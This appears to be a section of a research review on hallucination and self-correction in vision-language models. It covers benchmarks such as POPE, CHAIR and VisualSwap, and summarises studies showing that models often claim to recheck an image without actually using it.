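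### Showing the model its earlier answers

In *History-Guided Iterative Visual Reasoning with Self-Correction* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model describes the image, then answers the question with that description in the prompt. In each later round, the prompt also includes all previous answers, with instructions to keep one if it is right or give a new one if all are wrong. After every second round without a repeated answer, the model writes another description. The process stops when an answer appears twice, or after ten rounds.

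Averaged over five datasets, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 40.1% to 72.8%, compared with 55.5% for a vote over five samples. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B rose from 41.7% to 65.3%, compared with 53.8% for voting. For Qwen, the image description reached 70.9% without the repeated rounds of review, so those rounds added only 1.8 points.

The baselines also look unreliable. On ScienceQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B both scored 40.16% with the standard prompt and 40.75% when asked to think step by step. Two different models would rarely match to two decimals twice, so a fault in the prompt or the scoring may have lowered both models' scores. If so, much of the reported gain could come from avoiding that fault.

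Yang, Peng and colleagues count 2.57 to 4.04 calls per question, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, against five for voting. This count seems to leave out the calls that describe the image, because one description and two matching answers already take three calls, more than the reported low of 2.57. With the descriptions included, their procedure needs about four to six and a half calls, so it does not clearly use fewer calls than voting.

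In another test, the experimenters listed only incorrect earlier answers, and Llama's accuracy on ScienceQA was 83.3%, compared with 78.9% under the normal procedure. They take this as a sign that wrong answers do not mislead the model. But they needed the answer key to select those answers, and on a question with two options, listing only wrong answers leaves only the right one.

### A second look without a review

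In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeat the input instead of the answer. Their method, second-look prompting, puts the image and question in the prompt twice, so the model can use the question when processing the second copy of the image, but not the first. The model then answers once, so it has no earlier answer to keep or change.

All 12 models tested improved on average across 12 benchmarks, by between 0.1 and 1.7 points. GPT-5.4 mini gained 1.7 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.3 and Gemini 3 Flash gained 1.1. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for nine of the 12 models. Newer open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B, gained more, between 1.6 and 4.0 points, and Qwen3.8-27B's gains persisted when it reasoned at length.

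Part of the benefit of repeating the image comes from extra computation rather than a better view of the image. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 1.1 points higher on reasoning tests with a blank white image between two copies of the question than with the real image repeated. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 1.9 points lower with the blank image, so the content of the second image mattered for that model. Repeating the image did not improve counting (−0.1 points on CountQA) and reduced accuracy at locating objects by 1.1 points.

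Each method used one call, but second-look prompting roughly doubles the number of input tokens. The measured delay changed by at most 0.16 seconds on average for any model family, partly because most models wrote shorter answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did not compare second-look prompting with voting or self-review on the same budget. Its gains are smaller than those from voting in most of the studies above, but it requires neither several answers nor a model that can judge its own work.

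## How hallucination is measured, and what longer reasoning does to it

Most of the comparisons so far counted right answers. But a model can answer correctly after describing things that are not in the image, and a wrong answer doesn't always mean it misread the image. To find out whether reflection reduces hallucination, researchers need tests that count the statements the image doesn't support.

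### Four kinds of hallucination

A model can invent an object, such as a dog in an empty street, or give a real object the wrong attribute, such as calling a red car blue. It can also miscount objects or get a relation wrong, such as placing a cup on the wrong side of a plate. Models are more prone to some of these errors than others. MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, scores models out of 200 on each kind. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 scored 176 on whether objects exist and 151 on colour, but only 125 on counts and 114 on positions, weaknesses that a test of object existence alone would miss.

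A reasoning error is different from a hallucination. Suppose a chart has bars of 40 and 25, and the question asks for the difference. A model that reads both bars correctly but answers 25 has made a reasoning error. If it instead reads the first bar as 60 and answers 35, it has hallucinated, although its subtraction is right.

*See, Think, Use* (2026) uses extra questions to measure perception and reasoning separately. The model draws a box around every instance of an object, which tests what it sees, and answers the original question from a written description, which tests its reasoning. A third measure, use, is how often the answer follows the model's own perception across pairs of images that differ in a relevant detail. In tests on two model families, answers followed perception except when the image contradicted a common expectation. For example, a model shown a photograph of a five-legged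 dog may see the fifth leg and still answer "four".

### POPE and the habit of saying "no"

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in an image. Half of the questions name an object that is present. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of choosing the absent objects: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear together with those in the image. The last, called adversarial, detects models that guess from context, for instance by reporting a fork because there is a plate.

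A false "yes" is a hallucination and a false "no" is an omission, but POPE's accuracy score treats them alike. A model that always says "no" never hallucinates and scores 50%. Precision and recall reveal such a habit. Precision (P) is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of present objects that the model confirms. Because half of the objects are present, the share of absent objects that the model claims to see is

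false-yes rate = R(1 − P) / P

On a hallucination test using COCO photographs, Yin and colleagues report a precision of 93.3% and a recall of 72.7% for Qwen-VL, an early model in the Qwen family. The model therefore reported about 5% of the absent objects as present and missed 27% of the present ones, so more than four fifths of its errors were omissions. LLaVA-1.5 also missed 27% of the present objects, but reported about 10% of the absent ones as present.

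Accuracy can improve while hallucination gets worse. Yin and colleagues adjusted Qwen-VL's internal activations to make it more truthful, and its accuracy rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. But recall rose to 87.3% while precision fell to 87.9%, so the model claimed to see about 12% of the absent objects, more than twice as many as before. A review that made a model more hesitant would make it hallucinate less but miss more real objects.

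### CHAIR and the reward for saying less

CHAIR scores free descriptions. It compares the objects in a caption with the objects that human annotators listed for the image, and it has two versions:

CHAIR-I = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Suppose a caption names ten objects, two of them invented, so CHAIR-I is 20%. After reviewing it, the model writes a shorter caption that names five objects, all real. CHAIR-I falls to 0%, but the number of real objects mentioned also falls, from eight to five. The model may have checked each object against the image, or it may simply have written less, and the CHAIR score is the same in both cases. Reporting the number of real objects mentioned alongside CHAIR would at least show that drop.

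The sentence version, CHAIR-S, depends even more on length. If each object has an independent 8% chance of being invented, a caption with five objects has a 34% chance of containing at least one invented object, and a caption with ten has a 57% chance.

Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. For R1-Onevision-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL, Fang and colleagues report a CHAIR-S of 36.7% and a CHAIR-I of 8.2%. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) reports 23.2% and 9.4% for the same model. CHAIR-S is higher in the first study but CHAIR-I is lower, which could happen if the model wrote longer captions in that study.

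### HallusionBench and model judges

HallusionBench includes visual illusions, charts and edited images. The edited images can show whether a model answers from memory instead of from the picture. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) used the benchmark's 951 questions that involve an image. The correct answer to 550 of them was "no", so a model that always said "no" would have scored 57.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 67.2%, with the 12.6% of its replies that gave no clear answer counted as wrong. The benchmark also includes visual reasoning questions, so a wrong answer is not always a hallucination.

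Other tests use a language model as the judge, so they can cover attributes and relations in free text. For example, Fang and colleagues computed the sentence-level hallucination ratio by having GPT-4o mini look for sentences in a description that contradicted human annotations of the image. This method may miss an invented detail if the annotations do not mention it, whereas CHAIR can count a real object as invented because the annotators left it out.

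Errors by the judge can also make improvements look smaller than they are. Suppose a judge flags 90% of hallucinated sentences and wrongly flags 10% of accurate ones. If 10% of a model's sentences are hallucinated, the judge flags 18% of all sentences. If a review then halves the true rate to 5%, the flagged rate falls only to 14%.

Even perfect grading of answers cannot show whether the model used the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images without supplying them. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. On six established benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images.

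GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% of the questions in MMMU-Pro correctly with images and 47.9% without them. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so luck explains part of the score without images, but GPT-5.1 still achieved nearly half of its advantage over guessing without seeing any images. A correct answer on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model described the image correctly.

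### Reasoning models against their base models

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of reasoning and hallucination. It compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The five tests (MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHal-Bench) focus on perception. The reasoning models did worse overall than their base models at both sizes.

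This comparison does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the extra training also changed the models in other ways. The kind of training also mattered. On four perception tests, the base model did best, followed by models trained only with reinforcement learning, and then by models that had first imitated written examples of reasoning.

Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention away from the image. The reasoning model they examined gave less attention to visual tokens and more to the user's instructions than its base model. The shift grew when they made it reason for longer. In one example, the model correctly reported a grey wall after a normal chain of thought but gave a wrong answer after a longer one.

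Attention to the image falls partly because attention weights add up to one, so added text tokens take some of the image's share. If every token received equal weight, an image of 784 tokens would get 89% of the attention alongside 100 text tokens, but only 44% alongside 1,000. Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because the instructions stay the same length as the model reasons, so their share should also have fallen, but it rose. Low attention to the image does not prove that the model needed more of it, so this is only evidence of a possible cause.

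### Making one model think for longer

To separate length from training, Liu, Xu and colleagues varied how long a given model reasoned, in three ways:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Token budget | Sets a hard limit on the number of reasoning tokens |
| Appending "Wait" | Stops the model partway, adds the word "Wait", and lets it continue |
| Steering | Changes the model's internal states to make its reasoning longer or shorter |

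For steering, they averaged a model's internal states over its long chains of thought and over its short ones. With d for the difference between the two averages and S for the state at a given layer, they replaced S with

S + αd

where α ranged from −0.15 to 0.15. A positive α makes the reasoning longer.

Performance generally rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer, but the best length depended on the task. MathVista benefited from longer chains, while performance on the perception tests peaked at short or moderate lengths. Chains with no real content lowered scores on both kinds of task, so the shortest reasoning was not the most faithful to the image.

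A chain of thought can grow longer without reflection if the model describes more of the scene or works through more steps but never returns to an earlier claim. Of the three methods, appending "Wait" comes closest to reflection because it prompts the model to check its reasoning partway through, whereas a token budget only determines where the reasoning stops. Tsui found that "Wait" helped text models correct errors planted in their own responses.

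Liu, Xu and colleagues report a similar trend across the methods, but their curves for the rise and fall come from steering. The curves therefore show the effect of making reasoning more like a model's long chains, whether or not those chains contain checks. Long chains also tend to come from hard questions, so the steering direction may partly reflect the model's uncertainty as well as chain length.

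### The RH-AUC score

A model may reason best at one length and perceive best at another, so a single test can be misleading. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore introduced RH-AUC, which combines results from several lengths. At each length, they measure reasoning accuracy R and perception accuracy H, where a higher H means fewer hallucinations. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the results by R, and compute the area under the curve:

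RH-AUC = Σᵢ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ)(Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

Suppose a model's reasoning accuracy is 40%, 45% and 50% at three reasoning lengths, and its perception accuracy is 60%, 62% and 58%. After rescaling, R is 0, 0.5 and 1, and H is 0.5, 1 and 0. The area under H plotted against R is 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625.

The test behind the score, RH-Bench, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. Some of the results, with accuracy at each model's ordinary length, are:

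| Model | Perception accuracy (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-3B | 52.8 | 45.6 | 0.53 |
| R1-Onevision-7B | 55.7 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 63.3 | 50.4 | 0.52 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | 62.0 | 54.0 | 0.55 |
| MM-R1-7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | 62.3 | 51.8 | 0.63 |

RH-AUC does not measure how rarely a model hallucinates. ThinkLite-VL-7B was more accurate than Ocean-R1-3B on both kinds of question, by 10.5 and 4.8 points, yet its RH-AUC is slightly lower. The rescaling is probably the reason. If it uses each model's own best and worst results, it removes the overall level of accuracy. In the worked example, a model that scored 20 points lower on every test would also have an RH-AUC of 0.625. RH-AUC would then describe how perception changes as reasoning improves, and a model that is poor at both could still score high.

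### From the chain to the answer

A hallucination in the chain of thought does less harm if the model corrects it before answering. Fang and colleagues therefore applied CHAIR separately to the chains and the final answers of two reasoning models, MM-Eureka and R1-Onevision. Most answers that followed a chain with an invented object also contained one, a higher rate than for Qwen2.5-VL, which does not reason before answering. Invented objects almost never appeared in an answer if the chain had none.

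Ma and colleagues found the same link in R1-Onevision-7B, with a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination in the reasoning chain and in the answer. They also compared the answer's attention to the chain and to the image, and found that the image received less than 4% of the total. The answer seems to depend mostly on what the model has already written, which leaves little opportunity to use the image to correct earlier errors.

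The comparison by Fang and colleagues does not establish a cause, although they describe it as a causal analysis. A cluttered or blurred photograph could produce errors in both the chain and the answer without one leading to the other. The comparison with Qwen2.5-VL is also uneven, because the images that led to faulty chains are probably harder than average. If the annotators overlooked a real object, CHAIR would count it as invented in both the chain and the answer.

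Shortening the reasoning chain had no large or consistent effect on hallucination. Fang and colleagues retrained five reasoning models on their own chains after cutting the 10% of tokens that carried the least information. CHAIR-S fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points for four models and rose by 3.3 points for R1-Onevision. Each point represents three of the 300 captions. The content of the chain may therefore matter more than a modest change in its length.

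### Do particular steps cause the errors?

Ma and colleagues argue that hallucinations are concentrated in what they call divergent thinking, steps in which the model follows associations instead of reporting what it sees. For example, a model that sees a table set for two might infer a restaurant, and then a waiter. If a lack of attention caused most hallucinations, they would probably build up gradually as the text grew instead.

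To test this, they divided R1-Onevision's chains of thought into segments. GPT-5 labelled each segment as divergent or normal, and three human annotators checked the labels. The hallucination rate was about five times higher in the divergent segments. However, some difference was to be expected, because a sentence that goes beyond what the image shows is more likely both to be labelled divergent and to be a hallucination.

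An intervention by Ma and colleagues gives the account some further support. In another reasoning model, PixelReasoner-7B, they discouraged words that the model could not tie clearly to any part of the image. Doing this only in divergent steps reduced CHAIR-S from 22.0% to 15.4%, while doing it only in normal steps reduced it to 21.8%. But they identified divergent steps by this same lack of a clear tie to the image, so the normal steps contained few words to discourage. The result therefore shows where the method works, but is weaker evidence that association causes hallucination.

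Using questions from RealWorldQA and MathVista, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* that hallucinations were about three times as common around connecting words such as "however" and "therefore" as in ordinary description. More than 70% of errors came right after points where the model was very uncertain about its next word. Their list of connecting words includes "wait", so the risk of hallucination is also high where a model appears to reflect. As with aha moments, though, models may simply write such words more often when a question is hard.

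### Newer thinking models

Later tests only partly confirm the pattern from 2025. Singal gave four newer models the same 1,000 adversarial POPE questions:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | No clear answer (%) | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 87.4 | 0 | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71.0 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 86.4 | 1 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.2 | 1 | 40 |

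Accuracy alone overstates how much thinking harmed Qwen3-VL's perception. The thinking model was much less accurate than the instruct model, but it invented fewer objects, and most of its lost accuracy came from questions that it never clearly answered. When it did answer, it was right 91.1% of the time.

The lower number of false "yes" answers is not clear evidence of better perception either. The thinking model gave no clear answer to 157 of the 500 questions about absent objects (31.4%). It falsely answered "yes" to 34 of the other 343, a rate of 9.9%, almost the same as the instruct model's 10.2%. For this pair, then, thinking barely changed how often the model invented objects when it gave a clear answer.

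InternVL3-8B wrote a chain of thought for only half of the questions. Its "yes" answers were wrong 6.0% of the time when it reasoned first and 13.1% of the time when it did not. This is the opposite of the 2025 pattern, but the two sets of questions may differ because the model determined which ones got a chain of thought.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found more hallucination in thinking models. They compared four thinking VLMs, from the Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.1V families, with three instruct versions on puzzles, mathematics and college-level questions. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained a visual hallucination or visual neglect, meaning that the model failed to use relevant parts of the image:

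| | Thinking (%) | Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a visual hallucination | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Of these, final answer right | 20.8 | 12.1 |
| Responses with visual neglect | 36.0 | 47.4 |
| Of these, final answer right | 15.3 | 20.4 |

The thinking models hallucinated more than the instruct models. They also recovered from hallucinations more often, but not often enough to make up for the difference. About 19.6% of their responses contained a hallucination and ended in a wrong answer, compared with 15.8% for the instruct models. The thinking models were still more accurate on all three benchmarks, for example 77.5% against 66.6% on MathVista, and they neglected the image less.

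Both studies can be right, because POPE checks only the final answer, while GPT-4o evaluated the whole response, including claims the model later dropped. A longer response also has more chances to include a false claim, so a higher rate per response does not imply a higher rate per sentence.

Nyandwi and colleagues also studied reflection separately from length. The thinking models corrected an earlier step in about half of their responses, and the instruct models in 4% to 15%. When thinking VLMs answered the same question eight times, responses with a self-correction were right 15 percentage points more often than those without. This result is more favourable to reflection than the results on length, but it depends on GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had access to the right answer, which may have influenced what it counted as a correction or a hallucination. The checks on its labels, against three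 other models and by hand, used text-only responses, so they provide little evidence of how well it recognises visual errors.

Model size may also matter. On two-option questions about three-dimensional scenes, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B from 53.4% to 67.0% but lowered that of Qwen3.5-4B from 58.6% to 54.0%. These figures measure accuracy, and the larger model could have improved by reasoning better about the same perception. Asadi and colleagues report that extended thinking made leading models more accurate on image benchmarks even when they received no image. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) reports that thinking versions of Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL did worse than instruct versions in image-swap tests, where experimenters replace the picture.

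For more recent closed models, *HalluWorld* (2026) suggests that the effect of longer reasoning depends on the kind of claim. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer perceptual errors (1.7%, down from 3.7%) but more errors about causes and effects (25.2%, up from 20.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. A model could answer the perceptual questions by reading the supplied context carefully, but the causal ones required it to predict what would happen next. *HalluWorld* is therefore only indirect evidence about images, but its results fit the finding of Ma and colleagues that models invent more when they move from reporting to speculation.

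## Whether a model that says it is looking again does so

A model that writes "wait, let me check the figure" and then repeats its answer may have checked the image and found no mistake, or it may not have used the image at all. The text looks the same in both cases, but researchers can tell them apart by designing a test in which checking the image would change the answer.

### Replacing the image partway through

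Shi and colleagues did this with VisualSwap, a test they presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. It has four steps:

1. The model receives an image and a question, and writes its reasoning and answer.
2. The experimenters replace the image with a near-identical one that has a different right answer.
3. They add a sentence to the end of the model's reasoning that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again".
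4. The model continues from there, and they score its final answer against the second image.

In one example, a line crosses two parallel lines at a marked angle of 60°, and the model correctly calculates that another angle is also 60°. In the second image, the marked angle is 50°, so the correct answer is 65°. After writing that it will check the figure, the model still calculates with 60° and repeats its old answer.

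The software processes the whole input again after the swap, so the encoder produces new visual tokens and only the model's written reasoning remains from the first image. The model receives the new image along with that reasoning, which describes the new image wrongly, and no indication that the image has changed.

The image pairs form a benchmark called VS-Bench. It has 800 pairs, 200 from each of four benchmarks of mathematics and college-level questions. Annotators made the alternative images with an image generator and kept the resolution the same. Five volunteers looked at 50 pairs each and found the important difference every time. Shi and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, because closed services do not let experimenters insert text into a model's own response. The table shows accuracy (%) for some of them. The last column covers a variant in which the user asks for the check:

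| Model | No swap | Swap, model's own phrase | Swap, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 79.6 | 61.8 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 84.9 | 36.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-Instruct | 63.3 | 29.0 | not tested |
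| ERNIE-4.5-VL-Thinking | 79.9 | 19.6 | not tested |

All 15 models lost accuracy, and the thinking models lost more than the instruct models in every family. The instruct version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 17.9 points, and the thinking version lost 48.3. When models saw each set of images separately, accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 points, so the second images were not much harder.

Shi and colleagues also report that larger models do no better, citing a 54.6-point drop in accuracy for the 235B thinking model and a 39.4-point drop for the 8B one. The larger drop mostly reflects a higher starting point, since all three Qwen3-VL thinking models in the table ended up between 34% and 37%.

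Scores fell sharply with more of the old reasoning. On MathVerse, one of the four sources, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 96.5% with none of its old reasoning, 58.5% with the first quarter of it and 22.5% with all of it. Even when the new image was unrelated to the question, the model detected the change in only 35.6% of cases.

One objection is that the added sentence is artificial, so Shi and colleagues also swapped the image at points where models had written such a phrase themselves. The thinking models did about as badly as before (35.2% for the 8B model and 35.3% for the 235B model), and the instruct models did worse.

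All of these runs included a promise to look again, so they do not isolate its effect. *Recompute or Reuse?*, an August 2026 study that uses the same image pairs, adds a control that replaces the promise with "Let me continue the reasoning." In four Qwen3-VL models, this changed the share of answers that fitted the new image by at most 0.8 percentage points.

### When the user asks for the check

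In the variant with a user's request, the experimenters closed the model's response and added the user message "Check the image again and re-examine." The image and the old reasoning were the same as before. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking recovered to 85.4%, so it could read the new image despite the long text in between.

Shi and colleagues then tested which part of the message helped. Empty turn markers had little effect (37.9% accuracy). An alarming notice about an image mismatch, placed inside the model's own response, raised accuracy to 47.8%. Only a meaningful request in a separate user turn brought accuracy close to its original level.

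They could test one closed model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in this way. It scored 86.1% with the image swapped and 88.5% without a swap. However, the new image arrived openly in the user's second message, which makes a change easier to notice.

### How much attention explains

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. For each new token t, they added up the attention weights on all image tokens v and averaged over the H attention heads in a layer:

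S(t) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵥ Aₕ(t, v)

In one layer of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the average attention score rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own phrase and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request. The second rise is about twice as large, but more than half of the difference comes from its lower starting point. In another layer, the scores after the phrase and the request were nearly equal, at 1.20 and 1.21. Accuracy was 34.1% in one case and 85.4% in the other, so the amount of attention to the image cannot fully explain the gap.

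In a direct test, doubling the attention weights on image tokens raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score from 36.6% to 54.8%. This was still well short of the 67.5% it reached after a user's request.

The model's own reflective phrases may also coincide with some shift towards the image. *OPD-Aha* (2026) compared responses at their first reflective word with matched positions in responses that had none. After the reflective word, the earlier text contributed less to the model's predictions, and the image contributed more after a short delay. This fits the modest rise in attention that Shi and colleagues measured. Such a shift can still be too weak to overturn a long chain of reasoning. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) argued, from attention weights and a measure of dependence on the image, that visual reasoning models have difficulty reflecting on visual information.

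### Reusing earlier observations

*Recompute or Reuse?* tests whether a model that does not work out its answer from the new image instead reuses observations from its earlier reasoning, such as "the marked angle is 60°". The study covers 16 models and includes only image pairs where the model answered both images correctly when it saw each one alone, which leaves 4,159 combinations of a model and an image pair.

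The experimenters removed different parts of the old reasoning and let the model continue. They then checked whether its answer fitted the current image, the old image or neither (averages over the models, in %):

| Removed from the old reasoning | Fits current image | Fits old image | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 78.8 | 8.4 |
| Other text of similar length | 15.8 | 77.1 | 8.6 |
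| Observations and deductions | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.5 |

They also measured how strongly each model preferred the current answer y to the old answer y⁻. With ℓ for the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, the preference is

m = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y⁻)

Removing the observations and deductions raised m by 2.07 on average, while removing the final answer raised it by 0.07. For answers of one token, a rise of 2.07 multiplies the odds of the current answer over the old one by about eight, and a rise of 0.07 multiplies them by about 1.08. Reversing the order of the observations also weakened their influence, but much less, raising m by 0.45. A connected argument seems to influence the model more than the same sentences out of order.

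The contrast with the final answer is probably overstated. A program counted any sentence with a number, an option letter or a word such as "line", "therefore" or "answer" as an observation or deduction. These sentences often state the answer before the end of the reasoning, so removing them also removes those earlier statements, whereas removing only the final answer leaves them in place. Because the rules were so broad, there may also have been too little other text for a fair comparison of equal length.

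*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for the general idea. It had Qwen2.5-VL-32B count objects of a given colour in part of a scene, and cut the attention from the model's answer to the image at different moments. Cutting it before the model had written down the colours reduced accuracy more than cutting it afterwards. The researchers also replaced the stored image information with that of another scene. This moved the model's answers towards the other scene's count, again more before it had written down the colours than afterwards.

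Reusing a written observation is usually sensible, because a model that has read a chart correctly does not need to read it again for every step. But if the observation is wrong, the later steps depend on the text that most needs checking.

### The pull that remains after a correction

Even when a model switches to the current answer, the old reasoning is still in its input. *Recompute or Reuse?* examines 2,456 cases of this switch. The experimenters deleted the observations supporting the new answer, left the current image in place and let the model continue. They did the same with responses generated without the old reasoning in the input.

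The share of old answers rose from 9.8% to 69.0% in the first group, but only from 1.3% to 7.2% in the second. The extra rise is

(69.0 − 9.8) − (7.2 − 1.3) = 53.3 points

or 53.4 before rounding. This is a harsh test, since it removes the new argument and keeps the old one. With both arguments intact, models rarely went back. When the user asked the same question again, the old answer was only about one point more common than in models without the old reasoning.

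A new calculation was harder. When the user asked for twice the value, for example, models that had corrected themselves were right 54.0% of the time, compared with 72.9% for models without the old reasoning. The models that had corrected themselves did not make more errors based on the old value, so the old reasoning seems to have disrupted the calculation without supplying a false number.

### Blocking access to the old reasoning

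The fix proposed in *Recompute or Reuse?* is an attention firewall. The user asks the same question again, with an instruction to use only the current image. The software then prevents every token of this message and of the new response from attending to the old reasoning. If q is one of these new tokens and k is a token of the old reasoning, it adds

M(q, k) = −∞

to the raw attention score, which makes the weight exactly zero. For all other pairs M is zero, so the image and the question remain available. The block has to cover the user's message as well, because its tokens could otherwise absorb the old reasoning and pass it on to the response.

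In 1,800 cases from five Qwen models, the firewall raised the share of answers that fitted the current image from 35.3% to 53.6% and cut the share that fitted the old image from 39.2% to 3.7%. The share that fitted neither image rose from 26.1% to 43.2%, as these answers replaced many of the old ones.

The firewall also broke 110 (17.6%) of the 625 answers that already fitted the current image. It fixed about 445 (38%) of the 1,165 that had fitted only the old image or neither image. The net gain was large because so many answers were wrong to begin with.

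A result of 53.6% is still low, considering that these models had answered every question correctly when they saw only the current image. A limit of 256 tokens per response may be partly responsible. With the firewall, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the old answer only 1.0% of the time but the current one only 35.8% of the time, which suggests that many of its responses ended too early. Starting a new conversation might well have worked better, though the firewall has much the same effect, because a model that cannot read its earlier reasoning is no longer reviewing it.

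The study also casts doubt on how reliably a user's request gets a model to look at the image again. In a preliminary test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the new user message without the block did not clearly increase the share of current answers (+3.0 points, 95% confidence interval −2.3 to 8.2), and it made old answers 19.5 points more common. The test used different wording from Shi and colleagues and scored answers with a simple matching program, but the recovery they found may not extend to every model and every request.

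### A swapped image and a misread one

In ordinary use, the image stays the same, and the practical question is whether a model can correct its own misreading of it. VisualSwap differs from this situation in two ways.

The swap test is easier than correcting a real misreading in one way and harder in another. It is easier because the model can usually read the second image, as its accuracy without a swap shows. A real misreading may come from a detail that the encoder lost or that the model gets wrong every time, and then looking again will not help. The test is harder because the old reasoning is usually right about the first image, so it is coherent from start to finish. Reasoning based on a real misreading may contain a warning sign, such as a result that matches none of the answer options.

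*Recompute or Reuse?* includes a check on mistakes that models had made themselves, with the original images left unchanged. The models received the same instruction to re-examine the image, either with their faulty reasoning or without it. The fix rates (%) were:

| Model | With faulty reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.8 | 46.1 |
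| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 25.6 | 52.0 |

This is the most direct evidence that the problem goes beyond swapped images, and the thinking models were again more affected. But the test included only questions the model had first answered wrong, so it gives no break rates. A fresh attempt will also get some questions wrong that the model had right, and keeping the old reasoning may prevent those errors. The table therefore does not show that removing the reasoning raises overall accuracy.

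Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, planted one false statement at the start of a model's reasoning and left the image unchanged. They tested ten open-weight reasoning models on photographs, charts and mathematics problems shown as images, and counted only questions that a model could answer without the false statement. On photographs, the models recovered the right answer 49.8% of the time, ranging from 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B. With a neutral sentence in the same place, accuracy was 94.3%. Recovery was no better (47.5%) on questions that the models had answered with a probability above 99%, so uncertainty about the image was not the main cause of the failures.

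When the experimenters replaced the photograph with a written description containing the true fact, average recovery rose from 50% to 86% on questions the models could answer from either one. Models can therefore correct their own earlier statements, but they do so less often when the evidence is an image. This may be partly because comparing two sentences is simpler than comparing a sentence with a picture.

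Models recovered more often on charts (69.1%) and mathematics (77.6%), where a false number is more likely to conflict with something else. Qwen3-VL-30B recovered on 92.3% of the mathematics problems, whereas the thinking model of that size scored 26.6% after a swap in VisualSwap. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that models can overcome a single false statement much more easily than a complete chain of reasoning built on one. VisualSwap probably overstates how often a model will persist in a small error.

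Lyu and colleagues also found that models that accepted the false statement still attended to the object it described, but almost never questioned the statement in their reasoning. Steering their attention did not help. But a model can also follow the image without mentioning a conflict, so neither a claim to have checked nor the lack of one is reliable evidence of what the model did. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, planted errors in reasoning about 100 short videos. The five models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters, openly corrected the error in fewer than 10% of cases. When the error was a false attribute in the first step, Qwen2.5-VL-7B silently ignored it and followed the video 49% of the time.

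### Why looking again can still break right answers

A user's request restored most of the lost accuracy in VisualSwap, whereas the review messages in the study by He and colleagues mostly lowered accuracy. The two results are compatible because swapping the image makes the old answer wrong whenever it was right for the first image, so a model that discards its answer and starts again rarely gives up a correct one.

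When the image is unchanged, a good model's first answers are mostly right, and simply running it again makes as many right answers wrong as it corrects, on average. Even if the model fully uses the image on its second attempt, it only produces another single-pass answer. To become more accurate, it must read the image better the second time or be able to tell which of its two answers is right.

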